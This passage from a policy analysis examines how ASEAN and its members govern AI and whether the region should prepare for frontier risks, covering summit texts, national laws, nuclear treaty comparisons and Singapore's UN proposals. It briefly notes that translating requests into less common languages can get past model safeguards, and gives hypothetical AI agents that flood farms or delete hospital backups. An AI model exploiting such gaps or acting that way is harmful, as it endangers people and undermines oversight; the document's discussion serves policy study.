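The Cebu statement also discusses at length the kinds of harm that concern people who worry about frontier risk. Leaders reaffirmed that Southeast Asia should stay free of nuclear weapons and "all other weapons of mass destruction", named "biological emergencies" among the hazards converging on the region, and welcomed a cybersecurity strategy for 2026 to 2030 meant partly to protect critical information infrastructure. None of these passages mentions AI. A paragraph on science mentions AI alongside biology, but it covers health research, followed by a study of the region's work in engineering biology, the design of organisms for practical uses.

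The split probably follows from ASEAN's separation of digital policy from security policy, since each branch contributes its own part of the summit text. It matters less in practice for cyberattacks than for weapons, because ASEAN has a regional computer emergency response team, launched in Singapore in October 2024, through which members exchange warnings about attacks. The team's work would cover an attack run by an AI agent whether or not leaders say so. No equivalent body in the statement is responsible for assessing whether AI makes a biological weapon easier to build.

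At meetings in Manila in July, foreign ministers from ASEAN and its dialogue partners welcomed the end of negotiations on the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, according to ASEAN. The agreement provides for cooperation on AI as one of several emerging technologies.

The 49th summit took place in Manila from 15 to 17 November. Leaders discussed energy security, food security and economic cooperation, among other topics (Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026)). AI came up mostly in meetings with individual partners, who each stressed a different aspect of it. India and ASEAN committed to using AI responsibly to predict disasters, warn people and coordinate the response, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026). This is a good use of AI, but it is unrelated to restricting the most capable models.

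Malaysia went further, calling for ASEAN and China to work together on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards against emerging AI risks (The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026)). Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, also argued that global technology corporations must not be allowed to dictate how AI develops or who governs it (The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026)). Anwar's point is closer to the frontier debate than anything in the Cebu statement, because it concerns the few companies that build the models rather than the many that use them. But a government could accept it and still do nothing about frontier risk, since complaints about the power of technology companies can be about taxes, jobs, data or national pride. ASEAN also uses the phrase "emerging risks" for scams.

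In his July speech in Shanghai, Kao had already proposed closer coordination with China on standards, training and "cross-border data and safety norms". China is one of the two main sources of the region's frontier models, so an agreement on safety norms could in principle affect their developers directly. Kao did not specify any norms, and he praised the EU, American and Chinese approaches in the same paragraph.

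### Singapore's agenda for 2027

Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, the bloc's sixtieth year. At the closing ceremony in Manila, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the theme would be "deeper integration, wider partnerships" and spoke of steps towards a single ASEAN market, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026).

Singapore's announced AI plans fit that theme. Baharudin (2026) reported in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* that Singapore would promote shared AI tools and make it easier for firms in the region to use data across borders. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said Singapore would build on the Philippines' effort to get small businesses to use AI. Adoption therefore looks likely to lead the agenda for a second year.

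This is a little surprising, because Singapore takes frontier risk seriously elsewhere. At the United Nations in September, its foreign minister proposed common rules and testing standards for AI and raised the possibility of a new international institution (CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026)). The announced priorities fit two explanations. Singapore may think ASEAN is the wrong place for the subject, or, as a chair that needs consensus from eleven governments, it may have picked topics on which they already agree.

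The chair's priorities do not settle whether frontier risk will be on the agenda. Singapore will chair both ASEAN and the working group on AI governance in 2027, so it will have more influence over the region's AI texts that year than any member has had since the first guide. If frontier risk stays off the agenda, it will not be because the chair lacks expertise.

### National laws

Binding duties on developers are more likely to come from national legislatures than from a regional treaty. Vietnam has gone furthest. Its National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into three levels of risk. The highest covers systems that could do significant damage to people's lives, health or rights, or to national security. The middle level covers systems that could mislead or manipulate people who do not realise they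 are dealing with AI, and everything else is low risk.

These levels depend on the harm a system might do, not on the amount of computation behind its model or on tests of what the model can do. A hospital program built on a small model could therefore be placed in the top level, while a general chatbot built on a frontier model might be placed in the middle one, because its most visible danger is that users will mistake its output for a person's. The wording on damage to life is broad enough to cover a system that helps with weapons, but sorting systems by their expected use is a poor way to find out that a system does this.

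Singapore relies mainly on voluntary guidance and testing tools, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty there on developers to evaluate their models.

In 2025, Malaysia announced plans for its own AI law. The law's wording matters beyond Malaysia partly because the country will host the network's secretariat, and officials who have to apply a threshold at home would bring that experience to regional meetings. It also matters because Malaysia hosts large data centres for foreign companies, so a compute threshold in the law could apply to computers big enough to reach it. Gobind's phrase for the network's role, "regulatory preparedness", would fit a law with a compute threshold and one modelled on Vietnam's three levels equally well.

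## The case for keeping to present harms

Many people who make or study AI policy in Southeast Asia agree with the ASEAN guides' priorities. ASEAN justifies them briefly, saying that everyday risks are here now and frontier risks are not yet widespread. Ministers, officials, scholars and companies have made a fuller case with four arguments. Fraud and deepfakes already hurt people, and governments know what to do about them. The region has almost no frontier developers to regulate. Several states lack the staff that any AI rules would need. Finally, strict early rules could drive away investment.

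### How the region ranks AI risks

The best evidence on what the region's officials and experts worry about comes from Chua and colleagues, whose study was published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Two of the three authors work for AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, which held six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had their own session, and the other eight countries shared three. More than 1,000 people took part. The 29 panellists came from governments, universities, companies and civil society, and included at least one expert on each of the eleven countries. Chua and colleagues also did desk research and asked the panellists to check the country profiles.

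Most of the concerns were practical. Panellists discussing the Philippines worried that AI could shrink the outsourcing industry, which employs about 1.3 million people. Those discussing Indonesia feared that AI would set impossible targets for gig workers, and those discussing Singapore brought up scams. Participants in the Cambodian discussion agreed that "social risks" are the most pressing for a country that uses technology rather than developing it. None of the eleven profiles lists AI help with weapons or loss of control of AI among the main points from the roundtables.

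The organisers also asked panellists and listeners how a government should divide its resources between existential risks, meaning threats to humanity as a whole, and societal risks such as misinformation and job losses. Close to 70 percent favoured the societal side. This is striking because people who attend events run by an AI safety organisation probably worry about extreme risks more than most. But they were not a representative sample of the region's officials or its public, and the question left out risks that fall between the two categories. For example, an AI agent shutting down a country's hospitals for a week would be a frontier risk, but it would not threaten humanity and has little in common with job losses.

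Chua and colleagues only half agree with their audience. They rate strategies for catastrophic risk as highly important but only moderately urgent, because many members have to build basic capacity first and nobody has settled on good strategies even globally. Yet they rate preparation for frontier AI as both highly urgent and highly important, and call the region's neglect of it "dangerous". (Their "frontier AI" includes generative AI in general, so some of this preparation would be for deepfakes.)

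Public opinion doesn't settle the matter either. The 2021 World Risk Poll surveyed 125,000 people in 121 countries, according to Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (2025). In Southeast Asia, 36 percent of men and 30 percent of women expected AI mostly to help people over the next twenty years, compared with 42 and 35 percent worldwide, as Roupakia reports. These answers predate ChatGPT, and a pessimistic respondent could have been worried about fraud or about something much worse.

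### Harms that people already suffer

AI-made fraud and lies are already easy to see. After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, profiteers posted fabricated videos of the damage to attract clicks. Bias is harder to see, but Elina Noor, who studies technology policy in the region, pointed out in Carnegie Council's *Ethics, Digital Technologies, & AI* that minority languages are often missing from the data used to train algorithms. Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act* adds that models' weakness in such languages can lead to toxic as well as biased answers.

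Governments also have tools for these problems. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said in July 2024 that the country was more excited than worried about AI but needed specific laws on election deepfakes (Kok 2024, *Singapore minister says future without international AI framework 'messy'*). Parliament passed one that year, which bans altered content that misrepresents what a candidate said or did. According to Marketing-Interactive, Teo later noted that the 2025 election had largely escaped a spike in malicious deepfakes. This does not prove that the law worked, since few people might have tried anyway. Singapore has also planned an Online Safety Commission with power to have harmful content disabled or to restrict the account of the person behind it, according to Petir's *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026), a page from the ruling party.

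*From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024) suggests a simpler route for other members. Instead of drafting a new AI law, a government could amend its copyright and e-commerce laws so that victims of AI misuse can go to court.

But this route depends on the courts. Fong cites 2021 World Bank figures for the rule of law, in which ASEAN's high-income members average the 89th percentile worldwide, while Vietnam is at about the 49th and Myanmar at about the 6th. A woman in Yangon whose face appears in a deepfake has little hope of a court order. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* points out that the ASEAN guides have no enforcement mechanism, so they would not help her either. The claim that present harms have known remedies is therefore true for Singapore but much less so for the poorer members. Supporters of the present emphasis can reasonably reply that this is a reason to finish the work on fraud before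 starting on anything else.

The best objection is that the region's scam problem grew while governments waited. In October 2025 Teo herself listed misinformation, online harms and scams as areas where governments know the consequences of "not having acted early enough", and hoped they would not "make the same mistakes" with agentic AI (Teo (2025), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)*). Yeong Zee Kin, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, has likewise said the region should "not just wait for the disruption to happen" (Gordon (2024)).

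Supporters can answer that early action is only worth taking if it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-assisted epidemic has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 100,000 people in the region, an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. If a small office in Vientiane could cut that risk by only one part in a thousand, it would save one expected life every ten years, and the same staff would do more good answering calls from fraud victims. If it could cut the risk by a tenth, it would save ten expected lives a year and might be the better use of staff. The disagreement is therefore as much about what a Southeast Asian government can achieve as about how likely disaster is. Both are factual questions, though the likelihood is very hard to estimate. How much more weight to give deaths in a single disaster than the same number of separate deaths is a value judgement.

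### Almost no developers to regulate

Cambodia's officials see their country as a consumer of AI. Chua and colleagues report that it therefore aims to govern how people use AI inside the country and to avoid heavy burdens on developers. The same reasoning applies to most of the region. If Thailand adopted the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, no Thai model now on the market would come close to it.

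Huang and Lee make a broader version of the argument in an article on LawTech.Asia. They write that the EU's AI Act emerged from "fundamentally different contexts" and that ASEAN countries must "chart their own regulatory pathway". They see the two guides as a good starting point for this. Huang heads AI policy for Google in the Asia-Pacific but wrote in a personal capacity.

The premise that the region builds almost no frontier models is easy to check and currently true, but it could become false if a foreign company trained one in a Malaysian data centre.

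But a country without car factories can still set brake standards for imported cars, and the EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that put their models on the European market. Governments could also place duties on buyers. A health ministry, for example, could accept only models with published safety tests, but someone in the ministry would have to understand the results. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argues in an interview republished by BIIA, a trade association, that civil servants must develop "their own understanding of frontier AI" even in countries that do not build it.

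The analogy with cars is limited because customs officers can hold a car at the port, while a model reaches its users over the internet. A developer could ignore a small country's rule or stop selling there. Rules can still work in a country without local developers, but their effect depends on whether foreign companies would rather comply than leave.

### Too few regulators and engineers

In June 2024 a cyberattack hit the data of 282 Indonesian government agencies, and a year later the agencies had recovered only 2 percent of it. Better security and backups would have helped them in a way that a capability threshold for AI models would not. Cases like this make persuasive the argument that a government that cannot yet protect its own files should learn to do that first.

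Some Southeast Asian countries are short of laws, skilled staff and money. Chua and colleagues found that, as of mid-2025, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no consolidated data protection law and Laos had no AI rules, even voluntary ones. Panellists on Timor-Leste wanted to start with basic digital literacy, privacy law and cybersecurity. Skilled people are also hard to keep. One AI safety worker at the Philippine roundtable said that an internship with an American or British non-profit could pay 26 dollars an hour, while a job at a large consulting firm in Manila paid about four. Fong cites a 2023 industry survey that put the Asia-Pacific's shortage of cybersecurity staff at 2.7 million, two-thirds of the global gap. Data protection authorities are the obvious candidates to regulate AI, but according to Fulcrum, the commentary site of ISEAS, some would need more staff and money first.

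Frontier work is expensive by comparison. Chua and colleagues put the budget of Singapore's AI safety institute at about 37 million US dollars. Laos could not justify an institute like that, and nobody seriously proposes one. It is harder to say whether smaller steps would also take staff away from basic work.

Incident reporting is the clearest example of a measure that could address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Huang and Lee note that the 2025 Guide already recommends standardised frameworks for managing AI incidents. A bank in Manila could use such a system to report a cloned voice that tricked a customer, and an electricity company could use the same form to report an AI agent that broke into its control room. The form would need another question about how severe the harm was or could have been, and the agency would need a number to call when the answer was alarming. Both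 uses would share the website, the legal basis and most of the staff.

A defender of the present emphasis could accept all this and still point out that the region lacks the experts to act on the reports. Collecting them is easy, but someone has to spot the one that matters among thousands of complaints about fake investment adverts and know what to do about it.

Countries could also share experts. *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025), from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, supported ASEAN AI Safe as a way to pool resources and expertise. Chua and colleagues propose a regional taskforce on frontier and catastrophic risk, partly so that national governments can concentrate on basics. They suggest paying for it from existing Japanese and EU funds for ASEAN. After a review, it would close or merge into the working group on AI governance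 unless members voted by consensus to keep it. The taskforce would cost Laos little, but it would still draw on a small group of specialists, mostly in Singapore, whom the region also needs for its work on scams and bias.

Limited capacity seems a strong reason for the poorer states not to set national thresholds or build testing institutes, but a weak reason not to add a question to a form or send an official to a regional meeting. ASEAN could measure the burden directly by asking members how many staff they have working on AI and what those people would stop doing to take on this work.

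### Investment and adoption

ASEAN's preference for light rules predates its guides. In October 2023, while a draft of the first guide was circulating among technology companies, senior officials in three member states said the EU had moved to regulate before AI's harms and benefits were fully understood. "We still want innovation," one of them said, according to Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*. Technology executives liked the draft because it limited the compliance burden in a region where laws are already complicated. A commentator on the LSE (2024) blog expected the hands-off approach to give firms more room to experiment and to benefit the region's technology in the long term.

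AI could add a lot to the region's economy, but nobody knows how much. Google estimates up to 270 billion US dollars, while ASEAN has used a figure of about a trillion by 2030. Companies that sell AI benefit from large estimates and light rules, so although they may be right, there is reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

According to Fong, compliance with rules of this kind costs the smallest firms most per employee, because they have to hire consultants for work that large firms do in-house. She worries that this will widen the gap between large and small companies, and suggests tax breaks or grants to help. However, the costs she discusses come from dealing with present harms, through the checks on data, security and risk that the 2024 Guide recommends to anyone who uses AI. A rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would place no direct duty on a noodle shop in Penang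 that uses a chatbot to take orders.

The argument that a threshold would deter investment is also hard to reconcile with the argument that there is nobody to regulate. If a threshold would bind no company in the region, it seems unlikely to scare any away. Supporters can reply that foreign companies would react by delaying new models in the region or building their data centres elsewhere, and that small firms would then lose access to the best tools. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about a few large companies, and it would be better to check it than to assume it.

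Rules may help adoption. Experts at the Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia sessions told Chua and colleagues of a growing awareness that safety provisions are a precondition for responsible development rather than an obstacle to it. People who expect to lose their savings to a cloned voice may avoid digital banking altogether. This argument supports rules on fraud more strongly than rules on frontier models, since few customers choose a bank based on whether the model behind its chatbot has dangerous capabilities, such as being able to explain how to grow a pathogen.

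Vietnam is the first country in the region with a binding AI law, according to Tech for Good Institute's *Governing AI in Southeast Asia*, so its experience can test the fear that binding rules deter developers and investment. That fear will look exaggerated if foreign developers keep selling the same models there as in Thailand and Indonesia, and if AI investment in Vietnam keeps pace with its neighbours'. Nine months after the law took effect, it is too early to tell. Even a clear result would be better evidence about rules for the uses of AI, like Vietnam's, than about thresholds for the most capable models.

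## The case for regional action on frontier risk

Other people who follow the region's AI policy think ASEAN should make its own preparations for frontier risk now, even though it has almost no developers to regulate. They argue that severe harm from AI can cross borders, and that most of the Southeast Asians who would suffer it had no say in how companies built the models. They also expect the governments of the countries that host those companies to look after their own citizens first.

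After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, China and the United States planned to open an AI "communication channel", according to CNA's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). In *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026), Phar Kim Beng, a Malaysian scholar of ASEAN, and Vic Li conclude from this that ASEAN needs its own AI governance. They expect such a hotline to manage crises between the superpowers, but not to save Southeast Asia from "the collateral damage of frontier tech".

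AI safety writers such as Chua and colleagues worry less about great powers and more about crime, weak defences and slow coordination between governments, but they reach much the same conclusion.

### Exposure without a say

AI Safety Asia held a session on cross-border crises at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. One of the cases was an automated infrastructure system that operates in one country, runs on servers in another and affects a third (AI Safety Asia, 2026). Suppose an AI agent in a Malaysian data centre controlled a dam in Laos and released so much water that it flooded farms in Cambodia. Each government would have some of the facts, and it is not obvious which would be in charge.

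Many AI harms stay within one country. If an AI system at a Manila hospital recommends wrong doses, it hurts patients there, and the Philippines can deal with it alone. The argument for regional action applies mainly to epidemics, cyberattacks and systems that several countries share.

The same attack may also do more damage in Southeast Asia than elsewhere. Jam Kraprayoon says in BIIA's *Southeast Asia’s AI edge lies in reading diverse risks and collective influence* that ASEAN may be more exposed to AI-related cyber risk because basic security is weaker in many of its countries. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) add in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement* that the region has unusually capable criminals, citing a UN estimate that hundreds of thousands of people work in scam centres, many of them trafficked there. An uplift study that tests a hacking tool on American students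 will not measure how much the tool would help a criminal business of that size in Myanmar or Cambodia.

Requests in less common languages can get past a model's safeguards. Anyone with a translation program can exploit a gap in the safeguards for Khmer, so the weakness matters outside Cambodia too. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to work with the region, and help finding these gaps is probably the best thing Southeast Asian researchers can offer them.

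The complaint that Southeast Asia has no say has some basis. Thailand and Vietnam did not attend the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, though Singapore chaired a session. In *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*, Trajano asks who will bear the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and who will have the power to shape its use, and argues that Silicon Valley cannot settle these questions alone.

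The practical reason for the region to prepare is that people there could be harmed and nobody else will prepare for them. A farmer in Laos who has never used a chatbot could die in an epidemic that someone used one to start. That would be unfair, and the developer may owe her family something. But the unfairness adds less to the case for preparing than it seems to, because she would need protection just as much if her government had attended every AI summit.

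Southeast Asia may not be able to rely on outside powers to manage frontier risk. *Asean must secure its AI sovereignty amid shifting geopolitics and geoeconomics* (Phar, 2026) treats an American aircraft carrier's departure from Japan for the Middle East in 2026 as a reminder that outside powers have global priorities, while ASEAN's priority is Southeast Asia. Access to AI models provides more direct evidence. A temporary American order restricted Mythos 5 to US nationals. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of a model that finds software flaws, its partners were large companies such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and included no Southeast Asian government.

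However, some measures taken elsewhere also protect Southeast Asia. If an American developer trains its model to refuse questions about growing pathogens, the refusals protect people in Indonesia as well as the US, and the US has good reason to want them because outbreaks can cross borders. A hotline that prevented a clash between American and Chinese forces would also greatly benefit the countries around the South China Sea. Southeast Asia does not get the same protection from work that other countries do at home, such as fixing their power grids' software, stocking vaccines and training staff to know whom to call. The argument that others will look after themselves first is therefore a good reason for ASEAN to prepare for harm, but a weaker reason for it to take over the job of preventing it.

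At the ASEAN meetings on 17 November 2026, Trump offered to work with ASEAN countries on superintelligence, which he said could create jobs and advance science and medicine, according to The Star's *Trump offers to work with Asean on superintelligence* (2026). The offer may give the region an opening to ask for more. A region with an agreed position on frontier risk could have replied with a specific request, such as early access to safety test results.

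### AI non-alignment

Phar's own remedy is broader than emergency planning. Phar, in *Asean must stay above the fray*, proposes an "AI non-alignment doctrine", after the Cold War policy of joining neither bloc. It has five parts:

- AI literacy in government, universities and industry
- awareness of "epistemic dominance", meaning that people absorb the assumptions built into foreign models
- foreign AI infrastructure that is transparent, auditable and compatible with local laws
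- trusted regional datasets
- an AI diplomacy platform in existing forums, including ASEAN Plus Three (with China, Japan and South Korea) and the East Asia Summit, which also includes the United States

His rule for the region is to "grow with all, but become dependent on none", which means neither rejecting foreign AI nor copying the whole American or Chinese industry. Nori, in *As the US and China compete over AI*, reaches almost the same slogan and explains its urgency by citing reports that Washington was preparing to encourage the countries in Pax Silica, its technology partnership, to choose between American and Chinese AI. In an essay for Malay Mail (2026), Phar and Luthfy Hamzah describe neutrality as the way ASEAN survived, but think ambiguity is becoming harder to sustain.

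Of Phar's proposals, only audits bear directly on frontier risk. The others concern dependence, culture and bargaining power, and a government could carry them out without checking whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Non-alignment might even add to the risk. A ministry that uses both American and Chinese models can keep working if one supplier cuts it off, but it has two sets of models to check for dangerous behaviour. This is an argument for putting audits first, since the other proposals make them more necessary.

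### What proponents ask for

The requests that deal with frontier risk itself are more modest. Ee and Kraprayoon want the world's AI safety institutes to test frontier models with regional partners who understand local languages and criminal activity. The Singapore AI Safety Institute had already joined its American and British counterparts in a joint testing pilot in November 2024. Nori asks for independent testing of "high-impact" systems. Chua and colleagues suggest that Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines lead the research and let the other members use the results. As a small first project, researchers could take requests that a popular model refuses in English, translate them into Burmese, Khmer and Lao, and record how often the model answers.

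Proponents also want governments to tell each other when something goes wrong. Chua and colleagues propose sharing records of incidents such as self-driving car accidents, medical misdiagnoses and prompt-injection attacks (hidden instructions that hijack a model). These incidents are not catastrophic, but governments could use the same channel to warn each other of worse ones. AI Safety Asia argues that governments already know how to cooperate in a crisis, but that the people who test AI systems in different countries lack personal ties. It says running tests together beforehand would make them more likely to trust each other's word in an emergency.

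For emergency planning, Chua and colleagues propose exercises in which officials work through an invented crisis, and an observatory to track AI agents and warn members about new risks. They want governments to study the social and economic effects of frontier AI first, then hold exercises, and then write strategies. That order seems too cautious, because an exercise on something like the Laotian dam would take a couple of days and probably teach ministries more than another study.

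Some proponents would also attach conditions to data centres. Nori would assess large foreign projects for their effects on energy, water, cybersecurity and local skills, but does not ask what models the companies would train there.

Finally, Chua and colleagues want a common ASEAN position on catastrophic risk that diplomats could take to global negotiations. It might include "red lines" for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. They also think ASEAN could connect the Western-led network of AI safety institutes with counterparts in India and China, because these groups have little contact with one another. ASEAN AI Safe could host much of this work.

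A common position requires consensus, which is hard to reach when members' circumstances differ so much. Tech for Good Institute's *Malaysia’s role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* notes that the risks will affect members differently because some are readier than others. Chua and colleagues suggest falling back on "ASEAN Minus X", a formula from economic agreements that lets some members go ahead without the rest. This would suit testing and exercises but would be less suited to diplomacy, because an AI company will take a position more seriously if Indonesia, which has the region's largest population, supports it.

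Others want binding law. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) cites the 2002 agreement on haze, the smoke that drifts across the region from forest and peat fires, as proof that ASEAN members can bind themselves by treaty. The example is discouraging, because Indonesia, the main source of the smoke, did not ratify the agreement until 2014, and haze still returns in dry years. An AI treaty would face a further difficulty, since the main sources of the risk are outside ASEAN.

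### The nuclear-weapon-free zone

The treaty that made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone is a more hopeful precedent. Ten states signed it on 15 December 1995, and it took effect on 27 March 1997, according to the United Nations' *Treaty of Bangkok*. Members promise not to develop, manufacture, acquire, possess or control nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China will sign nuclear-free zone treaty ‘without reservations’, says Tok Mat* (2025). They also promise not to test or use them, and not to let other states do so on their territory.

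The peaceful use of nuclear energy remains legal. Article 5 of the Centre for International Law's *1995 Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* (1995) covers safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

The treaty has a separate protocol for the five recognised nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Under Article 1 of the Centre for International Law's *1995 Protocol to the Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* (1995), they would agree to respect the treaty and not to contribute to violations of it. They would also promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members or anywhere within the zone.

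For almost thirty years, none of the nuclear powers signed. In an account for the United Nations, ASEAN lists objections about the South China Sea, the passage of nuclear-powered ships, and the ban on firing nuclear weapons from inside the zone at targets outside it. The zone includes members' exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and overlap with waters that China claims. The ban would prevent a US submarine, for example, from launching a nuclear missile from those waters at a target elsewhere. The parties called off a signing ceremony planned for 2012 because several of the powers wanted to attach reservations, which exempt a country from parts of a treaty.

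In 2023 ASEAN stopped insisting that all five sign together and began to explore separate signatures. In July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, announced that China would sign "without reservations" as soon as the documents were ready. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it was in contact with ASEAN about signing, according to The Financial Express' *Malaysia says China ready to sign SEA nuclear weapons-free treaty*. On 20 July 2026 the zone's commission was still reviewing progress in the talks on signing, according to *Vice Minister for Foreign Affairs Participates in the Meeting* (Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

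### How far the comparison holds

The Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty shows that ASEAN can make binding rules about a technology its members do not have. They renounced nuclear weapons, which none of them owned, so nobody at home lost money or power. A regional rule on training frontier models would be similar, as long as no company trains them in the region.

The treaty also gave ASEAN a request that it has repeated to the great powers for three decades. China probably pledged to sign partly because of its rivalry with the United States, since signing first would make it look like the better neighbour. The same rivalry might lead one of the AI powers to grant a safety request that the other refuses.

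The comparison with a nuclear-weapon-free zone fails on what members would have to give up. Inspectors can distinguish a hospital's radioactive isotopes from a bomb programme, so a country can give up the bomb and keep the isotopes. But the frontier model that writes a shop's invoices may also help an attacker break into a bank. A zone free of frontier models would therefore ban tools that ASEAN's leaders spent 2026 promoting. It would be more sensible to ban only dangerous capabilities, but someone would have to test every model, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. There would also be little to inspect, because a copy of an open-weight model fits on an ordinary disk.

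The protocol is also the wrong kind of commitment for most frontier risk, because it would stop five governments from using weapons they control. The people most likely to misuse an AI model are criminals or terrorists, who would not sign such a protocol, and loss of control could happen without anyone intending harm. If an AI protocol took thirty years to attract a signature, the models it described would be long out of date.

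Military AI fits the nuclear model better because governments buy and deploy the weapons. Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, proposes an agreement on weapons that can select and strike people without human approval. Humans would keep a veto over any lethal action, members would notify each other of tests and share a hotline for incidents, and the riskiest deployments would pause for three to five years. The agreement would take effect after a set number of ratifications, so one reluctant state could not block it. In Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide*, Ngô had earlier proposed a binding treaty or code on high-risk AI in general, partly to reduce "existential risks". The narrower agreement seems more likely to succeed, but it would not cover people who ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen.

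The lesser-known ASEAN Network of Regulatory Bodies on Atomic Energy (ASEANTOM) is a better guide for that kind of risk. No country in Southeast Asia generates nuclear power, yet the region's regulators use the network to share information on nuclear safety, train staff and prepare for accidents, including accidents in other countries. Vietnam has good reason to take part because China runs reactors at Fangchenggang, about 50 kilometres from the border. ASEANTOM does not need China's signature to do this work, and neither would a network of AI testers.

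Nuclear regulators have two advantages that AI testers would lack. A radiation detector gives a clear reading within minutes, whereas a test of a model's dangerous capabilities can take weeks and still leave experts in disagreement. And a 1986 convention requires a country to notify its neighbours of a nuclear accident that could affect them. Reports under the EU's and California's AI laws go to European and Californian authorities, who have no similar duty to notify Vietnam.

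## The case for leaving frontier risk to global bodies

A third view accepts that frontier risk is real but holds that ASEAN is the wrong body to deal with it. A duty to warn neighbours of an AI accident would do little for Vietnam unless it bound the United States and China, and ASEAN cannot bind either. On this view, the work belongs with the United Nations, the government institutes that test AI models, and talks among the states that host the developers. Southeast Asian countries with something to contribute can take part individually.

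Hardly anyone explicitly defends leaving frontier risk to global bodies, but Singapore comes close to this position in practice. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Josephine Teo gave the Digital Economy Framework Agreement as her example of cooperation within ASEAN (Teo (2026), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). Singapore's leaders mostly discuss weapons and loss of control in New York or with European governments.

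A good practical argument for leaving frontier risk to global bodies is that it avoids duplicate work. The refusals a developer trains into a model work in every country, so the developer needs to be asked for them only once. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* reports UN secretary-general António Guterres's argument that a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs and "protects no one". If ASEAN, the EU and the African Union each wrote a test of whether a model helps novices make biological weapons, developers would run three tests that measure much the same thing, and the few specialists able to design one would be spread across three teams.

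### Singapore's proposals

In September 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement led by Norway and Finland. Leaders and ministers of 19 other countries and the president of the European Commission also signed. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Section 2.2 of the 2025 Guide has no capability threshold for convening states, though the signatories did not say what the thresholds should be.

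Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, went further at the General Assembly on 26 September, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. He described three dangers: loss of control of autonomous systems, misuse by people who want weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption. He thought superpower rivalry and the money involved made it too late to halt AI development, so he asked for rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems can do. He wanted UN members to consider a framework convention on AI safeguards and perhaps a new institution, and said that any lasting arrangement must give every state a stake.

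A framework convention starts with principles and regular meetings and leaves most firm duties for later. The climate convention dates from 1992, for example, but rich countries agreed to binding emission targets only in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took effect in 2005. As models for the institution, Balakrishnan mentioned the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which agrees technical standards, and the IAEA, which also carries out inspections. He described its intended function as "setting common technical standards", which is closer to the ITU's role and would be easier for Washington and Beijing to accept.

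Balakrishnan was blunter at an Asia Society discussion the same week. He said loss of control is "a very real risk" and that anyone who claims absolute control of an AI system's kill switch "is fooling you" (IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026)). Twenty months earlier, the working group that Singapore chairs had put the same risk under "future consideration". AI models had improved a great deal in between, and a text that eleven governments must approve is usually more cautious than one minister's remarks.

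Wong's own proposal is smaller and could produce results sooner. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he told an online meeting of leaders on 28 October that what people know about the safety of frontier models comes from the models' developers. Users also run into failures and near misses, but there may be no existing duty to report them. He suggested that willing countries agree on categories of incident, exchange reports securely and learn from the difficulties before considering a wider scheme.

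His model is aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Teo had made a similar comparison in September (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Suppose an AI agent at a hospital in Penang deleted the backups it was meant to protect, and a technician restored them within the hour. Nobody would be hurt, and perhaps nobody outside the hospital would hear about it, but a hospital in Oslo that used the same agent would want to know.

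Singapore can also bring developers and governments together. At a closed-door meeting beside its cybersecurity conference in October, countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI for faster reports when attackers use AI systems (Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*).

### The Singapore Consensus and the safety institute

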